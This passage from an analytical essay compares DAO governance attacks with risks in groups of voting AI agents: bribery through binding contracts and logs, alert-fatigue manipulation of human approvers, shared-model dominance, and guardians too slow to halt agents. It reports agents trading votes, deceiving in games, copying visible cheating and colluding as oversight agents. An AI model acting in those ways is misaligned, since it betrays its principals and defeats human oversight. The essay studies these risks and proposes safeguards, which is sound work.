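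Hired weight should therefore be a serious problem in groups that anyone can join, and a minor one where each known principal has a fixed number of votes. The clinics are safe in this respect, because a supplier can't add a sixth clinic. An open group would be evidence against this prediction if it controlled something valuable for years, never checked who was behind its agents, and still withstood serious attempts to outnumber them.

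### Bribery

Vote buying in DAOs relied on buyers being able to check votes and on programs that could make the payments automatically. Both conditions could also hold among AI agents.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system for enforcing agreements between agents that don't trust each other. The agent doing the work runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof. In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip and visa. The Airlock holds a €300 fee and releases it when the agent proves that the work is complete, so the family can't withhold the fee and the agency can't collect it early.

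A vote buyer and a seller want the same two assurances. The system's guarantees are meant for honest trade, but they apply whatever the purpose of the deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes binding commitments in general as "dual-use", because they help agents cooperate but also make threats and extortion more credible.

An easy way to test this prediction is to add binding contracts to the election game run by Seyedin and colleagues. Nothing enforced deals in the original game, and the two sides rarely both kept a deal. If the lack of enforcement was the reason, agents with binding contracts should keep most of their promises, and bribes should change more results. If neither happens, easier enforcement matters less than the DAO record suggests.

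Logs can help or hinder bribery, depending on whether the agent or its principal is selling the vote. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tamper-evident records of agents' actions across several organisations. A principal could use such a record to catch an agent that had traded its vote for a favour, but a principal who was selling the vote could use the same record to prove to the buyer how the agent voted.

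An agent's code matters less than its logs for this purpose. If votes are public, a buyer can check them without seeing the code. Code becomes useful when the ballot is secret or the promise concerns a future vote, but it is difficult to prove what an agent's code will do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a secure chip's proof of which program ran reveals little about the program's behaviour if the code is secret. The survey describes a partial solution, in which a language model audits the code and the chip's proof ties the audit to that exact version. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes secure chips as well suited to agents that run open models on local hardware. Another method is to have several computers repeat the work, but this is generally unsuitable for agents that use a company's model over the internet.

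In theory, agents could also make deals by reading each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs can cooperate in a single encounter if each bases its choice on the other's code. Early versions were brittle because they worked only if the two programs' code matched exactly. Language models in such games have both cooperated and deceived. For now, bribery through logs and automatic payments looks more practical.

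Austgen and colleagues show that the more widely voting power is spread, the larger a bribery scheme has to be. Negotiating with thousands of people is slow, but software could make the same offer to thousands of agents at once. Spreading votes among many agents may therefore protect a group less than spreading them among many people.

### Low turnout

Small token holders don't vote because the time and fees outweigh what they expect to gain. An agent can read a proposal quickly and at little expense, so it can vote every time. That would remove the low turnout that let attackers win majorities cheaply at BonkDAO and Term.

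In the earlier example of a DAO with 10 million $1 tokens and a $2 million treasury, low turnout let an attacker win with about $0.5 million of tokens. Suppose agents now vote with 90% of all tokens that the attacker doesn't own, and all of them oppose the raid. The attacker needs x tokens, where

x > 0.9 × (10 million − x),

which gives x > 4.74 million. Even if the price didn't rise, the votes would cost more than twice what the treasury holds.

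But if the agents mistake the raid for a routine proposal, high turnout gives the attacker a landslide.

Ballandies and colleagues note that agents can also draft proposals and submit them to a blockchain in much less time than people need. Other agents could read all of these proposals, but their principals could not. If a personal agent of the kind Buterin proposes refers 1% of proposals to its user, an increase from 200 proposals a month to 20,000 would raise the number the user has to consider from two to 200. The user will probably then stop reading them carefully.

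Algithami describes a scenario in which an attacker exploits this fatigue by manipulating an agent into sending human approvers repeated harmless requests until they approve without looking. The attacker then slips in a harmful request that looks similar. Synthetify's attacker did something comparable with filler proposals, although nobody there was reading proposals even before the filler began.

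People may also trust agents too readily. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that users may rely on errors when an agent states them confidently, and that an agent's explanations can encourage users to delegate even when the explanations don't show that delegating is justified. An agent can also mislead with true statements by choosing which facts to mention.

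Groups of agents will therefore probably have high turnout and rarely miss a quorum, but remain vulnerable to proposals that agents wrongly treat as routine. This prediction would be wrong if principals kept checking and overruling their agents with the same care even as the number of proposals grew.

Johnson's system shows how a group could use agents' constant attention. An uncontroversial entry goes through if no agent objects within three to six hours. Agents that approve everything can't help a bad entry pass, because the system counts only objections at this stage. In most DAOs this rule would be dangerous, because silence usually means nobody looked. Agents that are always watching make it safer, but if they all miss the same problem, a bad entry passes without a vote.

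### Dominance

In DAOs, a few people held or controlled most of the votes. Among agents, one operator could gain many votes by running many copies of an agent, which is the familiar problem of Sybil identities. Votes could also be concentrated in a less familiar way if many honest principals choose agents that run on the same model. No single principal would own all those votes, but the model's developer could change them all with an update, and one misleading text could fool all the agents.

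*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed constitution for economies of AI agents, illustrates what is at stake. In one calculation, each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to cheat, independently of the others. If two of three agents must cheat to win a vote, the chance that at least two are willing is

3 × 0.12² × 0.88 + 0.12³ ≈ 4%.

If one operator secretly runs all three, the chance is 12%, so the extra agents add no protection. The same is true if they share a flaw that makes them all cheat in the same situations.

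Xia and colleagues warn that votes by AI agents could come to reflect the preferences of a few model operators. Reid's team adds that in open settings, nobody can verify how many agents share a model. They also argue that dominance could grow, because more capable agents get better deals and their owners could spend the money on computing power that makes the agents more capable still. An experiment they cite supports the claim that more capable agents get better deals, but the rest is extrapolation.

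In experiments, models have shared many errors on ordinary questions, which is indirect evidence for this prediction. A more direct test would assign agents running on the same model to principals with opposing interests, then show the agents a misleading proposal. If most agents made the same mistake regardless of whom they represented, the model would in effect be a whale. If they split according to their principals' interests, sharing a model would matter much less.

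A limit on the total votes held by AI agents would be hard to enforce. Xia and colleagues point out that a DAO would first have to distinguish AI voters from people and link each person's accounts, and no current standard guarantees that.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents have some advantages over human voters. A DAO can't test how a stranger will vote before the stranger buys tokens, but a group of agents could require each candidate to vote on past proposals, including ones that emptied treasuries. The group could also keep detailed logs and replace an agent that failed.

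Testing is harder when several organisations take part, because none of them can inspect the others' agents. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in a shared environment, or tests against simulated partners where that isn't possible. Passing such tests would provide only limited reassurance. In a benchmark they cite, based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Xia's group examined five systems for AI participation in governance and found no study that measured agreement between AI and human decisions under attack.

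Replacement also has a drawback, because a developer could make a tiny change to a banned agent and relaunch it with a clean record (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). Punishment may not deter the agent itself either, since many agents don't remember earlier interactions. Johnson therefore relies partly on containing a bad agent, by limiting how often it can act or suspending its rights, and on notifying the person who runs it.

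Human delegates risk their reputations if they take a bribe, and token holders risk their savings. An agent has neither to lose, so it has less reason to refuse, but it may also have no use for the money. The agents that traded favours in Seyedin's experiment had instructions to maximise their earnings, but an agent that cared only about its principal's interests might refuse a bribe. Whether agents take bribes therefore depends heavily on their training and instructions, and the DAO record is a poor guide to how often they would.

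### Published safeguards

The usual substitute for a personal stake is a deposit from the principal. Algithami recommends that every voter put down a deposit and lose it if someone proves that the voter approved something malicious. *AgentCity* calculates deposits of $929,000 to $1.13 million for a high-risk task worth $100,000. Honest participants get their money back, so at 5% interest a year, tying up $1.13 million for ten days would cost only about $1,500. But few small clinics could raise the deposit, and a rule that excludes poorer members gives richer ones more control.

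Algithami also recommends checking voters' identities and choosing agents with different operators, locations and software. Rotating the voters would make it harder to build lasting influence. Reid's team similarly wants to link each agent to a verified principal, so that others can see when many agents belong to one person. These measures address the main weakness of open groups, but they require someone to issue and check identities, and an open group may have no one with the authority to do so.

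Algithami also recommends that voters publish signed reasons for their decisions. This would help investigators after an attack, but it would also give vote buyers proof of how the voters they paid had voted. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary markets, where public information can help cartel members check that the others are keeping their promises. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing tentative future prices. A group of agents could show the signed reasons only to an auditor, but the auditor would then become a target for bribery.

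Idowu's team also suggests rewarding the first agent that reports a conspiracy. This has worked on companies. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Agents that value a good score might respond to a similar reward, but an agent can't report a conspiracy it doesn't remember.

Johnson's simulation of hidden voting provides the most promising evidence for a specific safeguard. It used 100 simple agents, some honest and others lazy, faulty or malicious. When 40% of the agents were honest, 82.6% of the entries the group accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a plain majority vote. Letting agents see each other's votes reduced the share to 74.4%, a larger effect than removing any other part of the system.

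However, Johnson programmed 10% of the agents to copy the voter with the best reputation, so the benefit of hiding votes was partly built into the simulation. The simulation used no real language models, and the penalties for bad behaviour never came into effect. Vaid's experiments give some independent support for hiding votes, since real models often copied cheating they could see. Hidden voting also takes little effort to set up, so it is worth trying before the evidence is complete.

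Several other DAO safeguards would work differently with agents:

| DAO safeguard | Likely value for AI agents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot before voting opens | Useful in open groups | Weak against someone who registers early, since an idle agent ties up little money |
| High quorum | Low | Agents nearly always vote, so hostile proposals meet it too |
| Extra time after late votes | High | A short extension may be enough, because agents respond quickly |
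| Simulating proposals | High, since agents can check every one | Misses code that changes later |
| Leaving with a share | High where the group holds money | A false alarm could make many agents leave at once |

### When agents are faster than their guardians

A guardian can protect a DAO because a vote usually takes days. Agents could propose, discuss and approve something in seconds, before a person had read the first message. A guardian with the power to halt it would then be too late, as happened at Beanstalk.

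Giving people a short time to intervene may not help much either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The system's operators had one minute to override it but trusted it. A guardian who has to assess a complicated payment in a minute might do the same.

A group could appoint another AI agent as guardian. It would be fast enough but might share the voters' blind spots. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites warnings that even oversight agents could collude or fail together while each appeared to follow its own rules. An AI guardian is more useful if it can only pause a decision until a person reviews it. Its mistakes would then cause delays instead of losses, although too many false alarms would wear out the reviewers.

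Timelocks transfer well to AI agents when decisions can wait. The clinics order supplies once a week, so a day's delay before payment would hardly affect them. A group that made 1,000 purchases a day could not have a person check them all, since three minutes each would take 50 hours. It could delay only the largest purchases, but an attacker could then make many small ones instead.

Automatic limits deal with this better. Reid and colleagues recommend "circuit breakers" that cap how often agents act and how much they spend, like the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading programs contributed to the fall. A temporary halt gave people time to react.

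If a group can spend at most c per hour and its guardian needs T hours to respond, the most it can lose before the guardian steps in is

c × T.

With a cap of $500 an hour and a guardian who needs eight hours to respond, the loss can't exceed $4,000, however fast the agents act. The cap would also delay honest work, because an urgent $10,000 order would have to wait for a person. Reid's team acknowledges that the right limits are difficult to set. As with a DAO's spending cap, the agents must not be able to raise the limit by their own vote.
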